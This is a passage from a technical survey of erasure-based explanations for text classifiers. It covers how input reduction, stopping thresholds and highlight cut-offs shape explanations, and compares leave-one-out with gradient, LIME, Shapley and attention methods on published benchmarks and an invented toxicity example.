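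Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2023), in *Revisiting Pathologies of Neural Models under Input Reduction*, doubt that overconfidence fully explains why so few words can keep a prediction. They trained RoBERTa to judge whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it, or is not enough to decide, then made the model's confidence match its accuracy more closely. On VitaminC, one of their three datasets, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 4.0 to 1.7 points, but the length of the reduced claims barely changed, from 2.4 tokens to 2.3.

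This weakens the explanation less than it seems to, because the gap was measured on whole claims, and a model can be well calibrated on ordinary texts but overconfident on fragments. On random fragments of claims from FEVER, another of the datasets, the original model was right 64 per cent of the time, and its confidence was off by 28 points on average, presumably because it was far too high.

Their figures also suggest a less troubling cause. FEVER claims labeled "not enough information" shrank to 1.9 tokens on average, while supported and refuted claims kept 4.9. "Not enough information" is a reasonable label for a two-token claim. Carter and colleagues' algorithm returns nothing when the label is a default like this, but input reduction has no such safeguard.

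That can't explain everything. In COVID-Fact, the third dataset, people wrote the true claims and a language model made false ones by replacing a single word. Removing words reduced a false claim that suppressing the immune system raises the risk of lung failure to "is associated", which the model still classified as refuted with a confidence of 0.904. The word that determined whether the claim was true remained in only half of the correctly classified cases. Entropy training raised this to 60 per cent, but it made the model's confidence on whole claims less reliable than applying the same penalty to ordinary texts did.

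### An odd model or an odd input?

The leftover words may reveal a shortcut that the model also uses on whole texts. Or they may be an artefact, a fragment that happens to get the right label because the model behaves erratically on text unlike its training data. The search makes artefacts more likely, because it tries thousands of fragments and keeps those with high scores.

The evidence for shortcuts comes largely from images. In their later study, Carter and colleagues used backward selection to keep 5 per cent of the pixels in each small photograph, then trained new networks on those pixels. One type of network reached 92.5 per cent accuracy, the same as with full images, while people reached 19.2 per cent. The researchers take this as proof that the pixels contain real statistical patterns. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi got a similar result for text, with 94.1 per cent accuracy on reduced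 FEVER claims and 96.2 per cent on full ones.

But the selection itself can reveal the label. If someone kept only "my" from every toxic comment and only "is" from every harmless one, a new classifier could learn to separate them perfectly, although neither word is related to toxicity. Backward selection uses the whole input and tends to keep whatever supports the original model's prediction, so it could also leak that prediction. Randomly chosen pixels can't leak it, and networks trained on those reached about 50 per cent accuracy, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Small fragments therefore carry real information, but much less than the headline result implies.

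Another test is whether the fragments work on a different model. A shortcut in the data should affect any model trained on that data, while an artefact should be peculiar to one model. Feng and colleagues gave 150 reduced SNLI sentences to a second network, which predicted the same label 81.3 per cent of the time, far above the one-third expected by chance. SNLI is known to contain clues that let a model guess the label from one sentence alone. On images, a network classified its own 5 per cent fragments with 94.8 per cent accuracy, but a second copy, trained on the same data from a different random start, reached only 25.8 per cent. Carter and colleagues think each network learns different patterns from the same photographs. That may be right, but the results would look the same if the fragments were mostly artefacts.

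Shortcuts look like the better explanation for SNLI, but the images remain ambiguous. Some researchers use the method to find shortcuts. *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning* (2023) masks tokens in the order given by integrated gradients until a RoBERTa model changes its label, and collects the last fragment before the change.

Before trusting such a fragment, a developer can put it into other sentences. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) defines an explanation as sufficient only if every input that contains it gets the same label. "Idiot" meets this definition in the invented classifier because no other word can lower the log-odds. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, the premise describes a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street. The single word "dancing" was enough to keep the label "contradiction", though confidence fell from 0.977 to 0.706.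 Any decent model would surely accept "A man and a woman are dancing" as following from the premise, so "dancing" is enough for "contradiction" only when it appears alone.

Whether a few words are enough to keep the prediction depends heavily on what replaces the rest. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) tested Anchors, a method that looks for small sufficient sets, on film reviews. The sets covered about 1 per cent of the text. They preserved the prediction in 89 per cent of cases when the other words were varied at random, but in only 40 per cent when those words were replaced with a fixed filler. The paper also trains networks to output their own sufficient sets along with their predictions. These sets are larger but preserve the prediction more reliably.

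### Fragments in current language models

Recent work mostly shortens prompts and written reasoning, so it bears on the older findings only indirectly. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) took a prompt containing a worked example of turning programming instructions into logical formulas. They removed as much of the example as they could without changing the model's output on two test cases. Their algorithm, delta debugging, comes from software testing. It tries removing large chunks first, then smaller ones, and stops when removing any single remaining piece would change the output. Backward selection gives the same guarantee.

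Across six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, an average of 65 per cent of the characters were unnecessary. The two largest models could do without about 80 to 86 per cent, but a 24-billion-parameter model needed more of the text than one with 9 billion. The remaining text was mostly labels and formulas, without the explanatory prose. This looks much less pathological than reducing an input to "did", because the example is meant to show a format and the parts that show it remained. However, the test covered only one example for one task.

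The prediction for a long text will survive some deletion no matter which words are removed. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) therefore compares greedy deletion of reasoning steps with random deletion of the same number. Without such a baseline, one can't tell how much of the 65 per cent comes from an effective search and how much from a wordy prompt.

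Removing words can also make a current model more accurate. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) distinguishes words that the answer depends on from words that influence the model but aren't needed. Suppressing an unneeded word consistently raised accuracy, while suppressing a needed one lowered it in every setting. Confidence may therefore sometimes rise during input reduction because a distracting word was removed.

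Models that reason before answering may also infer missing parts of the input. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025, *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*) gave such models the answer options of multiple-choice questions without the questions. Reasoning improved accuracy on these incomplete inputs about half the time, and the models' written reasoning included strategies such as inferring the missing question. This is closer to a student's exam strategy than to exploiting a hidden flaw in the data, and Balepur and colleagues argue that success on partial inputs is not always a fault.

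*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, checks for shortcuts by having three language models answer from the options alone and then guess the question. If they get the answer right but the guessed question doesn't match the real one, the toolkit reports a shortcut. The same check could work for erased text. If a model answers "Colorado Springs experiments" when the question is just "did", we could ask it what the full question was. If it guesses that the question was how Tesla spent Astor's money, it has made a good inference from the paragraph; otherwise, its answer probably came from a shortcut.

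## When should the erasing stop?

Greedy erasure needs a rule for when to stop. Most of the examples so far stopped at a probability of 0.5, but researchers use many other rules, and different rules can give different answers for the same text and classifier.

### What the rules measure

| Stop when | What the result means |
|---|---|
| The label changes | Without these words, the text would have had a different label |
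| The output crosses a fixed value | These words alone keep the output above that value, or deleting them brings it below |
| The output has fallen by a set amount or share | Deleting these words costs the prediction that much support |
| A fixed share of the tokens is gone | These words ranked highest, whether or not they were enough to matter |
| The budget runs out | The search found no set within its limits |

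With two labels and a cut-off of 0.5, the label changes exactly when the output crosses 0.5. With three labels, the top one can have a probability of only 0.35 if the other two have less. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* counts a set of words as sufficient if the top label stays the same, so a set that lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.35 can still pass. The paper also tested Carter and colleagues' method on BERT classifiers. When mask tokens replaced the other words, the method's sets kept the label for 98 per cent of film reviews but only 49 per cent of SNLI sentence pairs. A label with a probability above 0.5 is always the top one, so the search on SNLI probably used a threshold below 0.5 or a different replacement from the test.

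One can also stop when the output has fallen by a set amount or share. This works even for texts far from any cut-off, but the stopping point can depend on which of the two is used. Erasing "gay" from the example sentence lowers the probability from 0.924 to 0.731, a fall of 0.193, or about 21 per cent. The search would end there if the rule required a 20 per cent fall, but continue if it required a fall of 0.2.

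Deleting a fixed share of the tokens makes texts easy to compare, but which attribution looks better can depend on the share. Suppose one method ranks the words "stupid", "idiot", "gay", and another ranks them "gay", "stupid", "idiot". After one deletion, the probability has fallen by 0 under the first ranking and by 0.19 under the second. After two deletions, it has fallen by 0.55 and 0.19, which reverses the order.

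Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, object to using the same share of words for every text in a dataset. The usual shares in their comparison were 20 per cent for three datasets and 10 per cent for a fourth, or about four words of a film-review sentence and 36 words of a medical abstract. For each text, they instead delete the top word, then the top two, and so on up to the usual share, and choose the number of words whose deletion changes the output most. Checking the output only after every 2 per cent of the tokens made this about seven times faster on long texts, with similar results.

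They report more faithful explanations, but they partly measure faithfulness by the same change in output that they used to choose the length. If further deletions never push the output back up, no shorter length can change the output more than deleting up to the limit does, so the choice of limit still matters. They also tried ending the search early, once the change in output was close to the largest so far, and this did worse. Plateaus like the one in the example could explain that.

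Slow searches need limits. Ramon and colleagues allowed two minutes per case, in addition to their limits of 30 features and 50 rounds. When a search reaches a limit, a flipping set may still exist, but sometimes there is none. On their Flickr data, each of the three methods found flipping sets for fewer than 29 per cent of the nonlinear model's cases, although the average case had only three features. Three features have only eight combinations, so lack of time can't be the main reason. In the failed cases, the model probably gave the same label even with every feature removed. Researchers should count such cases separately from searches that ran out of time.

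Unsolved cases can also distort averages. Ramon and colleagues calculated typical set sizes only from cases that every method had solved, which leaves out many of the hardest.

### Choosing the value

If a user wants to know why a platform removed a post, the right threshold is the one the platform uses. *P²CE* (2026), which presents a method for finding counterfactual explanations, defines a classifier together with its decision threshold. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) distinguishes explaining a model's score from explaining a decision based on it. A feature can change the score a lot without changing the decision, as "gay" does in the example at a threshold of 0.5.

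The platform's threshold should in turn depend on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a post is toxic with probability p. Removing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of removing a harmless post. Keeping it has an expected cost of p times the cost of keeping a toxic one. Removal is therefore the better choice when

p > cost of removing a harmless post / (cost of removing a harmless post + cost of keeping a toxic post)

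The threshold is 0.5 if both errors are equally bad, and 0.8 if removing a harmless post is four times as bad as keeping a toxic one.

Sometimes no single probability works as the stopping point for every case. Fernández-Loría and colleagues give the example of a bank that makes a loan despite a fairly high chance of default because the interest rate is also high. The bank compares expected profits, so explaining its decision requires removing a feature, recalculating the expected profit, and checking whether the decision changes.

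Developers who can't put numbers on the harm from each kind of error often use precision and recall to set the threshold. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are toxic, and recall is the share of toxic posts that the classifier flags. Developers measure both on held-out data, which are labelled texts not used in training. Raising the threshold usually increases precision, but it lowers recall or leaves it unchanged. A platform that wants 95 per cent precision would choose the lowest threshold that achieves it.

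Carter and colleagues say a threshold can be based on precision and recall, but they chose their own thresholds differently. For beer aroma, they looked at the spread of the predictions and picked 0.85 for strongly positive reviews and 0.45 for strongly negative ones, so that the two were far enough apart. For handwritten digits, they used 0.7 to make sure the network was confident. For networks that predict whether a protein binds to a piece of DNA, they used the 90th percentile of the predictions in each of 422 datasets.

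These thresholds are reasonable definitions of a strong prediction, but nobody makes decisions at those values. They also determine which texts get an explanation. A beer review with a prediction of 0.84 gets no explanation for a positive aroma, and about nine in ten DNA sequences get none by construction. A platform that did the same would first exclude borderline posts, whose authors have the most reason to appeal.

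The cost formula also holds only if the classifier is calibrated, so that about 80 per cent of the posts it rates at 0.8 are in fact toxic. Suppose the invented classifier were overconfident, and its developers corrected this by halving every log-odds value. The example sentence would go from 2.5 to 1.25, which is a probability of 0.777. At a threshold of 0.5, the correction would change no labels and therefore no flipping sets, because halving a number doesn't change its sign. At a threshold of 0.8, the sentence would no longer be labelled toxic, so there would be no toxic label to explain. For the same reason, differences in set size between two classifiers at a threshold of 0.85 may mostly reflect differences in their confidence.

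Ramon and colleagues instead set the threshold close to the rarer class's share of cases, which was about 4 per cent for newsgroup posts on atheism. This makes sense for rare classes, where a threshold of 0.5 may flag almost nothing. But the threshold has to be higher than the classifier's output for an empty text. If a tenth of comments were toxic and the invented classifier used a threshold of 0.1, it would label even an empty comment, which scores 0.119, as toxic, and no deletion could change the label. Something similar may have happened with the Flickr data.

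### Dips in the output

A search for a sufficient set has to continue after the output first falls below the threshold, because the output can rise above it again, as with the double negative "not untrue". Suppose a film-review classifier produces these results as the search erases the last few words.

| Words left | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| not, untrue, great | 0.95 |
| untrue, great | 0.38 |
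| great | 0.95 |
| none | 0.27 |

With a threshold of 0.5, stopping at the first crossing would return all three words instead of "great" alone. Carter and colleagues avoid this by always running the full sweep, down to an empty text. In their image of a handwritten 9, stopping early left a set of pixels with a probability of 0.700, while the full sweep found a much smaller set with a probability of 0.704, so the extra pixels did not raise the probability.

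Finishing the full sweep also takes very little extra computation when only a few words remain. If a 120-word review is down to five words when the output first crosses the threshold, the search has already taken 7,245 runs of the classifier, and finishing it takes another 15. Such dips may not be very common in text. In the beer reviews, the output fell quickly and steadily as the last few important words were removed.

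A search for a flipping set can stop when the label first changes, because the words deleted so far already form such a set. Further deletions may still change the label, though. In the film example, deleting "not" makes the review negative, but deleting "untrue" as well makes it positive again.

### The example at 0.8

At a threshold of 0.5, backward selection found two one-word sufficient sets in the example sentence, "idiot" and "stupid". At 0.8, it erases the words in the same order, but "idiot" alone reaches a probability of only 0.731, so the algorithm also puts back "gay", which raises the probability to 0.924. The remaining words, "My neighbour is a stupid", reach only 0.731, so the algorithm stops with one set. It misses the pair "gay" and "stupid", which would work just as well, because its sets can't share words.

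The smallest flipping set also changes, from the two insults to "gay" alone. The full range of thresholds looks like this.

| Threshold | Smallest flipping set | Smallest sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 to 0.37 | "gay", "stupid" and "idiot" | "gay", or "stupid", or "idiot" |
| 0.38 to 0.73 | "stupid" and "idiot" | "stupid", or "idiot" |
| 0.74 to 0.92 | "gay" | "gay" with either insult |

The classifier adds 1.5 points for "gay" in every row. But a moderator checking for bias would find that the word is enough for the label at a threshold of 0.3, has no effect on it at 0.5, and determines it at 0.8. Each finding is correct for a platform that uses that threshold, but none measures how strongly the classifier associates the word with toxicity. Leave-one-out on the log-odds, which needs no threshold, is better for that.

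The threshold should not be chosen to best match what people highlight, because this can hide other words the classifier relies on. Most people would mark the two insults, and the flipping set consists of exactly those words at thresholds between 0.38 and 0.73, the only range in which "gay" appears in none of the sets. The beer reviews carry the same risk. Lowering the threshold to 0.62 would make the sentences that people marked in the brown ale review sufficient, but it would hide the LSTM's reliance on other parts of the review.

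There seems to be little direct evidence on how much flipping sets and sufficient sets change with the threshold in real classifiers. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) comes closest. It studies counterfactuals, which are small, meaningful changes to an input that alter the prediction. Its experiments kept a pretrained network fixed and varied only the classifier head, the final part that draws the boundary between classes. Accuracy stayed largely the same, but the counterfactuals changed, depending on how close the boundary was and whether the data contained similar examples nearby. Moving the threshold also moves the boundary, so it probably has similar effects.

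Researchers should therefore report results for a range of thresholds, including the one in use and any others the platform might plausibly adopt. For sufficient sets, this takes almost no extra work. Backward selection continues until the text is empty whatever the threshold, so recording the output at each step of one run gives the first set for every threshold. Only the later sets need new sweeps, because they depend on which words were in the first one. Researchers should also use the same texts for every threshold. Otherwise, borderline texts drop out as the threshold rises, and that alone may change the average set size.

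Averaging over several numbers of deleted tokens, as Hase and colleagues and *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) do, is better than picking one number, but it is less informative than giving the separate results because it can hide a reversal. In the example, the ranking that starts with "gay" does better after one deletion, but its average fall over the first three deletions is 0.40, compared with 0.45 for the ranking that starts with the insults.

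### Cut-offs for highlights

Choosing which words to highlight requires a separate cut-off on the attribution scores. Because this cut-off doesn't apply to the classifier's output, keeping only the highlighted words may not preserve the label, and erasing them may not change it. With leave-one-out scores, a cut-off of 0.1 highlights only "gay" in the example sentence, and a cut-off of 0.2 highlights nothing. The Shapley values are 0.295 for each insult and 0.215 for "gay", so a cut-off of 0.1 highlights all three words and a cut-off of 0.25 highlights only the insults.

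Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, found little consistency in how researchers choose how many words to highlight. One earlier study highlighted the top six features, another the top eleven, and a third everything with a score above 0.1. A fixed score cutoff is a problem for long sentences, where individual scores tend to be smaller. Highlighting a fixed number of words can include some with low scores or leave out some that score nearly as high as the ones highlighted.

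The number of highlighted words also affects how similar the methods look. Kamp and colleagues compared six attribution methods on sentence pairs, using a smaller version of BERT. For most pairs of methods, agreement rose as the methods highlighted more words. This is partly inevitable, since any two methods agree perfectly once they highlight every word. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) warns that highlighting too few words leaves out important ones, while highlighting too many inflates agreement.

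Kamp and colleagues propose highlighting a word only if its score is above the sentence's average and above both neighbours' scores. This rule selected 4.5 words per sentence pair for one method and 7.3 for another, while people had marked about 4. For the two methods that gained most, the rule improved agreement over highlighting a few words, but not over highlighting more than five.

The rule treats neighbouring words with high scores as a single signal, which can cause serious errors. In the example, the two insults are adjacent and have equal Shapley values, so neither scores higher than its neighbour, and the rule, taken literally, highlights only "gay".

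A cut-off can produce an explanation even when the scores contain no information. The networks in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* score each part of the input and include it in the explanation if the score is at least 0.5. When the researchers almost removed the penalty for large explanations, the explanations for handwritten digits settled at half the image. They think training then barely changed the scores from their random starting values, about half of which were above 0.5.

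Choosing this cut-off by matching people's highlights works no better. Pham and colleagues tried 19 values from 0.05 to 0.95 and reported the best one for each method. On sentence pairs, the best value was 0.1 for both leave-one-out and marginalization when they counted words that at least two people had marked. When they required three people, it rose to 0.40 for leave-one-out and 0.45 for marginalization. The classifier and attribution methods were the same, so the change came from how strictly they counted the human marks. The gap between the two methods on F1, a measure of overlap with those marks, also grew from 0.020 to 0.064.

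In the example, tuning the cut-off for Shapley values this way would give a value such as 0.25, so moderators would see the two insults highlighted but not "gay". Shading each word in proportion to its score needs no cut-off, and would make "gay" nearly three quarters as dark as the insults.

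## How do erasure scores compare with those of other explanation methods?

Alternatives to leave-one-out include methods that use gradients or the network's attention weights, fit a simple formula to many altered texts, or average a word's effect over many combinations of other words. The methods often give different explanations for the same prediction, and most tests for choosing between them also use erasure.

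### How the other methods score a word

Gradient × input approximates leave-one-out with one forward and one backward pass. It scores token i as g_i · e_i, the dot product of the gradient and the token's embedding. A simpler version, the gradient norm, uses only the size of g_i. This score is never negative, so it measures how sensitive the output is to a word but not whether the word supports the label.

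Integrated gradients deals with the problem that gradients shrink towards zero when a model is confident. It averages the gradient at m points on a straight line from a baseline b, often all zeros, to the real embeddings:

score of token i = (e_i − b_i) · (1/m) Σ g_i(b + (k/m)(e − b)), for k = 1 to m

With enough points, the scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the text and for the baseline. Computing them takes m forward and backward passes. Most points on the line don't correspond to any text, since there is no word halfway between "idiot" and the baseline.

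LIME fits its weighted sum to the classifier's outputs for randomly erased texts by choosing the weights w that minimise

Σ π(z) · [f(z) − (w_0 + w_1·z_1 + … + w_n·z_n)]²

Each z describes one altered text, with z_i equal to 1 if word i remains and 0 if it was removed. The factor π(z) gives more weight to texts closer to the original. The score of word i is w_i. Computing the scores requires one run of the classifier per altered text, often several thousand runs.

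Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. For a text, one adds the words to an empty input in every possible order and averages the change in output when each word arrives:

score of token i = average over all orders of [f(earlier words and i) − f(earlier words)]

Exact Shapley values require running the classifier on every combination of words, which takes 128 runs for seven words and about 10³⁶ for 120. Shapley value sampling therefore tries a limited number of orders. KernelSHAP fits a weighted sum as LIME does, but uses a π that makes the weights approach the Shapley values as the number of altered texts grows. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that, even with such shortcuts, the computation needed for long texts limits large-scale use.

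Attention weights need no extra computation because the network calculates them anyway. The weight that token i gives to token j is

a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ exp(q_i · k_l / √d), summed over all tokens l

where q_i and k_j are lists of d numbers computed from the two tokens. A common score for token j is the attention it receives from the position where the network makes its prediction, averaged over layers. But the weights are never negative, and a large one shows only that the network passes on information from a token, not what it does with that information. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* reports that researchers often consider gradients more faithful.

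The invented classifier has no attention weights. In log-odds, the other methods score its three influential words as follows.

| Method | "gay" | "stupid" | "idiot" | Cost for a 120-word text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 121 runs |
| Gradient × input | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | m forward and m backward passes |
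| LIME | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 run per altered text |
| Shapley values (exact) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | about 10³⁶ runs |

The agreement among the last four depends on convenient assumptions. The gradient methods give no definite answer when the two insults tie, so the table assumes the software splits the slope evenly. If "idiot" added 3.1 points instead of 3, both gradient methods would give it all 3.1 and "stupid" nothing, while the Shapley values would be 1.6 and 1.5. The LIME row assumes half the words are missing on average and every altered text counts equally. If the typical altered text kept 80 per cent of its words, each insult would score 0.6, and as that share approaches 100 per cent, LIME's scores approach those of leave-one-out.

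### What 1.5 means

Each leave-one-out score measures the effect of deleting that word alone. Shapley values divide up the 4.5-point difference between the log-odds for the full sentence (2.5) and for an empty one (−2), by averaging what each word adds over every order in which the words could be added. "Gay" adds 1.5 in any order. An insult adds 3 if it comes before the other insult and nothing if it comes after, which averages 1.5. The Shapley values therefore credit both insults, while leave-one-out gives each a score of zero, but a moderator could wrongly conclude that deleting "idiot" would lower the log-odds by 1.5.

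Shapley values would also be the same if the classifier used a "min" instead of the "max". With the "min", an insult adds 3 only if it is added second, so its average is again 1.5. Deleting either insult would then remove the toxic label, whereas with the "max" both would have to be deleted. Leave-one-out scores differ between the two cases, with each insult scoring 0 under the "max" and 3 under the "min", so computing both kinds of score is worthwhile. A word with a high Shapley value and a leave-one-out score of zero probably has a substitute elsewhere in the text.

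### A broad comparison

*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) compared explanation methods on a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT. The networks classified pairs of sentences, film reviews averaging 835 tokens, and tweets.

They rated each method on five properties and rescaled the results to between 0 and 1. Two of the properties were agreement with words that people had highlighted and how well the scores predicted the classifier's confidence. Two more were whether similar activity inside the network came with similar scores, first across copies of a network and then across texts. For the fifth, they masked the highest-ranked 10 per cent of tokens, then the top 20 per cent and so on, and measured the area under the curve of the classifier's performance.

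The overall column below is the average over all nine combinations of task and network. The other columns give BERT's scores on the masking test, where lower is better.

| Method | Overall | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, size only | 0.74 | 37.1 | 50.2 | 37.0 |
| Gradient norm | 0.73 | 38.0 | 49.1 | 39.3 |
| LIME | 0.60 | 48.1 | 59.0 | 42.2 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.57 | 56.1 | 65.8 | 53.0 |
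| Leave-one-out | 0.54 | 55.2 | 69.0 | 52.2 |
| Gradient × input, averaged | 0.48 | 57.0 | 64.5 | 55.5 |
| Random scores | 0.30 | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |

Atanasova and colleagues conclude that gradient-based explanations are best and that leave-one-out, which they call occlusion, is among the worst. Gradients also took much less computation. For BERT on film reviews, leave-one-out took about 120 times as much computation as a gradient, LIME about 750 times and Shapley sampling about 4,500 times.

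The gradient method's advantage over erasure in the table may come from discarding the sign of the scores rather than from using gradients. Multiplying the gradient by the embedding gives one number for each entry of the embedding, and these numbers must be combined into a single score. Averaging them ranks the words exactly as the standard g_i · e_i does. This version, which approximates leave-one-out, did worse overall than leave-one-out itself. The successful version takes the size of the whole list, which discards the sign. Ranking words by the absolute value of their leave-one-out scores would have been a useful check.

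The film review results for BERT are also puzzling, because no method clearly beat random scores and leave-one-out did far worse. Long reviews repeat their verdict many times, which could reduce leave-one-out scores to noise, but noise shouldn't make them worse than random. The mismatch in replacements may have contributed, because leave-one-out replaced words with a zero value while the test replaced them with a mask token.

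The overall score also mixes plausibility with faithfulness. Of the tests for the five properties, only masking directly measures whether the top-ranked words affect the classifier's predictions.

### Tests with a known answer

Building a model whose behaviour depends on known words can avoid some of these problems. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. The model generates text instead of classifying it, but a good explanation method should still attribute the response entirely to the trigger.

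Leave-one-out scored a perfect 1.00, followed by Shapley sampling at 0.67, LIME at 0.37, KernelSHAP at 0.14 and integrated gradients at 0.04. With a second version of the model that responded less reliably to the trigger, every method scored below 0.1, though the ranking stayed the same.

Shapley sampling and KernelSHAP estimate the same quantity, so the gap between 0.67 and 0.14 must come largely from estimation error. A low score for "SHAP" may only mean that someone used too few altered texts. Software errors also affect results. Lee and colleagues found that a popular library applied one step of DeepLIFT, another gradient method, in the wrong place. Correcting this reduced the method's error on a toy task from 63 to 0.

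Leave-one-out works best when a text has a single trigger, because no other word can replace it. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, also tested the opposite case, where other words can. They gave film-review sentences random labels, so that the original words could not predict them, and then planted words that revealed the label. They trained a classifier on these sentences and measured what share of the planted words an attribution ranked at the top.

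When researchers inserted a single word such as "terrible" or "excellent", leave-one-out and LIME both found it every time. In another version, they changed common words throughout the sentence, for instance by using "a" for one label and "the" for the other. This affected 27 per cent of the words on average, so the clues were highly redundant. Leave-one-out found only 40 per cent of the changed words, compared with 65 per cent for KernelSHAP-style Shapley estimates, 63 per cent for LIME, 50 per cent for the gradient norm and 27 per cent for random scores.

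These two results are consistent with the behavior of the invented classifier. Leave-one-out works very well when one word determines the output and poorly when many words are each enough to produce it, so its rank among methods depends partly on how redundant the texts are.

Agreement between methods can't replace testing them against measured effects. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie, 2026) compared attributions for features inside the language model GPT-2 Small with the measured effect of switching those features off or turning them up. The methods agreed with one another (correlations from 0.42 to 0.80) but agreed poorly with the measured effects. The study covered internal features, not words, but several word-level methods could also share an error.

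### Agreement with human highlights

Many studies compare attributions with the words that people highlight. Atanasova and colleagues measured the agreement by average precision, which is highest when all the highlighted words are at the top of the ranking. For BERT on sentence pairs, the size-only version of gradient × input scored 0.62, leave-one-out 0.54, Shapley sampling 0.51, LIME 0.47 and random scores 0.30.

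They also scored untrained networks as a control, and the results show that such agreement can mean little. On film reviews, the gradient norm scored 0.108 for the trained LSTM and 0.106 for the untrained one, compared with 0.079 for random scores. Training therefore accounted for almost none of the gradient norm's small advantage over chance. One possible reason is that an LSTM responds more strongly to later words even before training, and reviewers often put their verdict at the end.

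People also disagree about what to highlight, and hate speech is one of the harder cases. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, *Learning to Explain* (2026) reports 0.84 for film-review sentences but only 0.46 for HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because two people checked film-review highlights that a language model had proposed, while three people annotated each hate-speech example themselves. Still, an attribution for a hateful post can score badly just because the annotators disagreed about what makes it hateful.

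For current language models, the simplest alternative to erasure is to ask the model which words mattered. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, asked four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters to classify texts and then pick out the relevant words. On English film-review sentences, agreement between the models' choices and people's was mostly moderate, at 0.4 to 0.6 on a similar scale. Agreement depended heavily on text length and task difficulty. On claims about climate change, agreement among the human annotators was only 0.36.

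Brandl and Eberle found that the words the models named did affect their decisions. Gradient × input and a related method tended to highlight formatting and structural tokens instead. Those tokens may have a large effect on the output, because a prompted model has to use the instructions and layout of the prompt to determine what kind of answer to give. Highlighting them may therefore be faithful, even though it looks wrong to a person.

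### When the test is also an erasure method

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency do not rely on human judgement, but both are erasure tests, so they favour methods that rank words by the effect of deleting them, as Pham and colleagues warned.

Researchers still use tests of this kind to show that a new method is better. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) attributes predictions by contrasting a network's internal activations. It reports an average AOPC 1.3 times that of the next-best method when the top-ranked tokens are removed first. *DeepFaith* (2025) reports that its method beat every other method on two film-review classifiers and matched the best on a news-topic classifier, as measured by a set of faithfulness metrics.

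Zhou and Shah show how extreme the circularity can be. One metric is how often deleting the top-ranked word changes the label. With two labels, no method can beat leave-one-out on this metric, because leave-one-out ranks first the word whose deletion lowers the output most. With three, deleting a word that lowers the output less could still change the label if all the lost probability went to one rival. Another metric is the correlation between a word's score and the effect of deleting that word alone. Leave-one-out gets a perfect 1 because the two quantities are the same.

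Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are harder to maximise because they involve several words at once, but one can search for the best ranking directly. Zhou and Shah average both metrics over every number of top-ranked words, from none to all of them, and subtract sufficiency from comprehensiveness. The full text's output cancels out, which leaves

Δ = average over k of [f(only the top k words) − f(text without the top k words)]

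The method builds the ranking one word at a time with beam search. It tries every word in first place and keeps the B best candidates, then tries every remaining word in second place, and so on. With B = 1, it keeps only the best option at each step.

The example sentence shows why this works better than plain greedy deletion. "Idiot" alone gives a probability of 0.731, and the sentence without it gives 0.924, a difference of −0.193. "Gay" alone gives 0.378, and the sentence without it gives 0.731, a difference of −0.353. The search therefore puts an insult first. It puts the other insult second, because the two insults alone give 0.731 and the sentence without them gives 0.378, and "gay" comes third. Because the search considers the probability from each word alone as well as the probability without it, it gets past the plateau where SEDC, the best-first search from 2014, gets stuck.

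Zhou and Shah tested the search on a RoBERTa classifier with film-review sentences averaging 19 words. The search results below use 100 beams.

| Method | Δ (higher is better) | Words deleted before the label changes | Label changes after deleting the top word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.720 | 25.2% | 25.0% |
| LIME | 0.649 | 28.1% | 25.5% |
| SHAP | 0.578 | 36.1% | 23.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.481 | 39.6% | 16.9% |
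| Leave-one-out | 0.469 | 40.6% | 26.4% |
| Gradient norm | 0.218 | 54.5% | 10.5% |
| Random scores | 0.006 | 72.3% | 3.4% |

Leave-one-out is best at choosing one word to delete, because it tests every single-word deletion, but it is poor at choosing several. Even with a beam width of 1, beam search reached a Δ of 0.697, well ahead of LIME, and took 0.38 seconds per sentence, compared with 4.75 for LIME.

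The speed advantage disappears on long texts. A single-beam search needs about n(n + 1) runs for n words, which is 380 runs for 19 words and 14,520 for 120. LIME doesn't have to use more altered texts as the length grows. If it uses 5,000 altered texts, as in the LIME-C study, the search needs more runs once a text has more than about 70 words.

### Use the search or distrust the metric?

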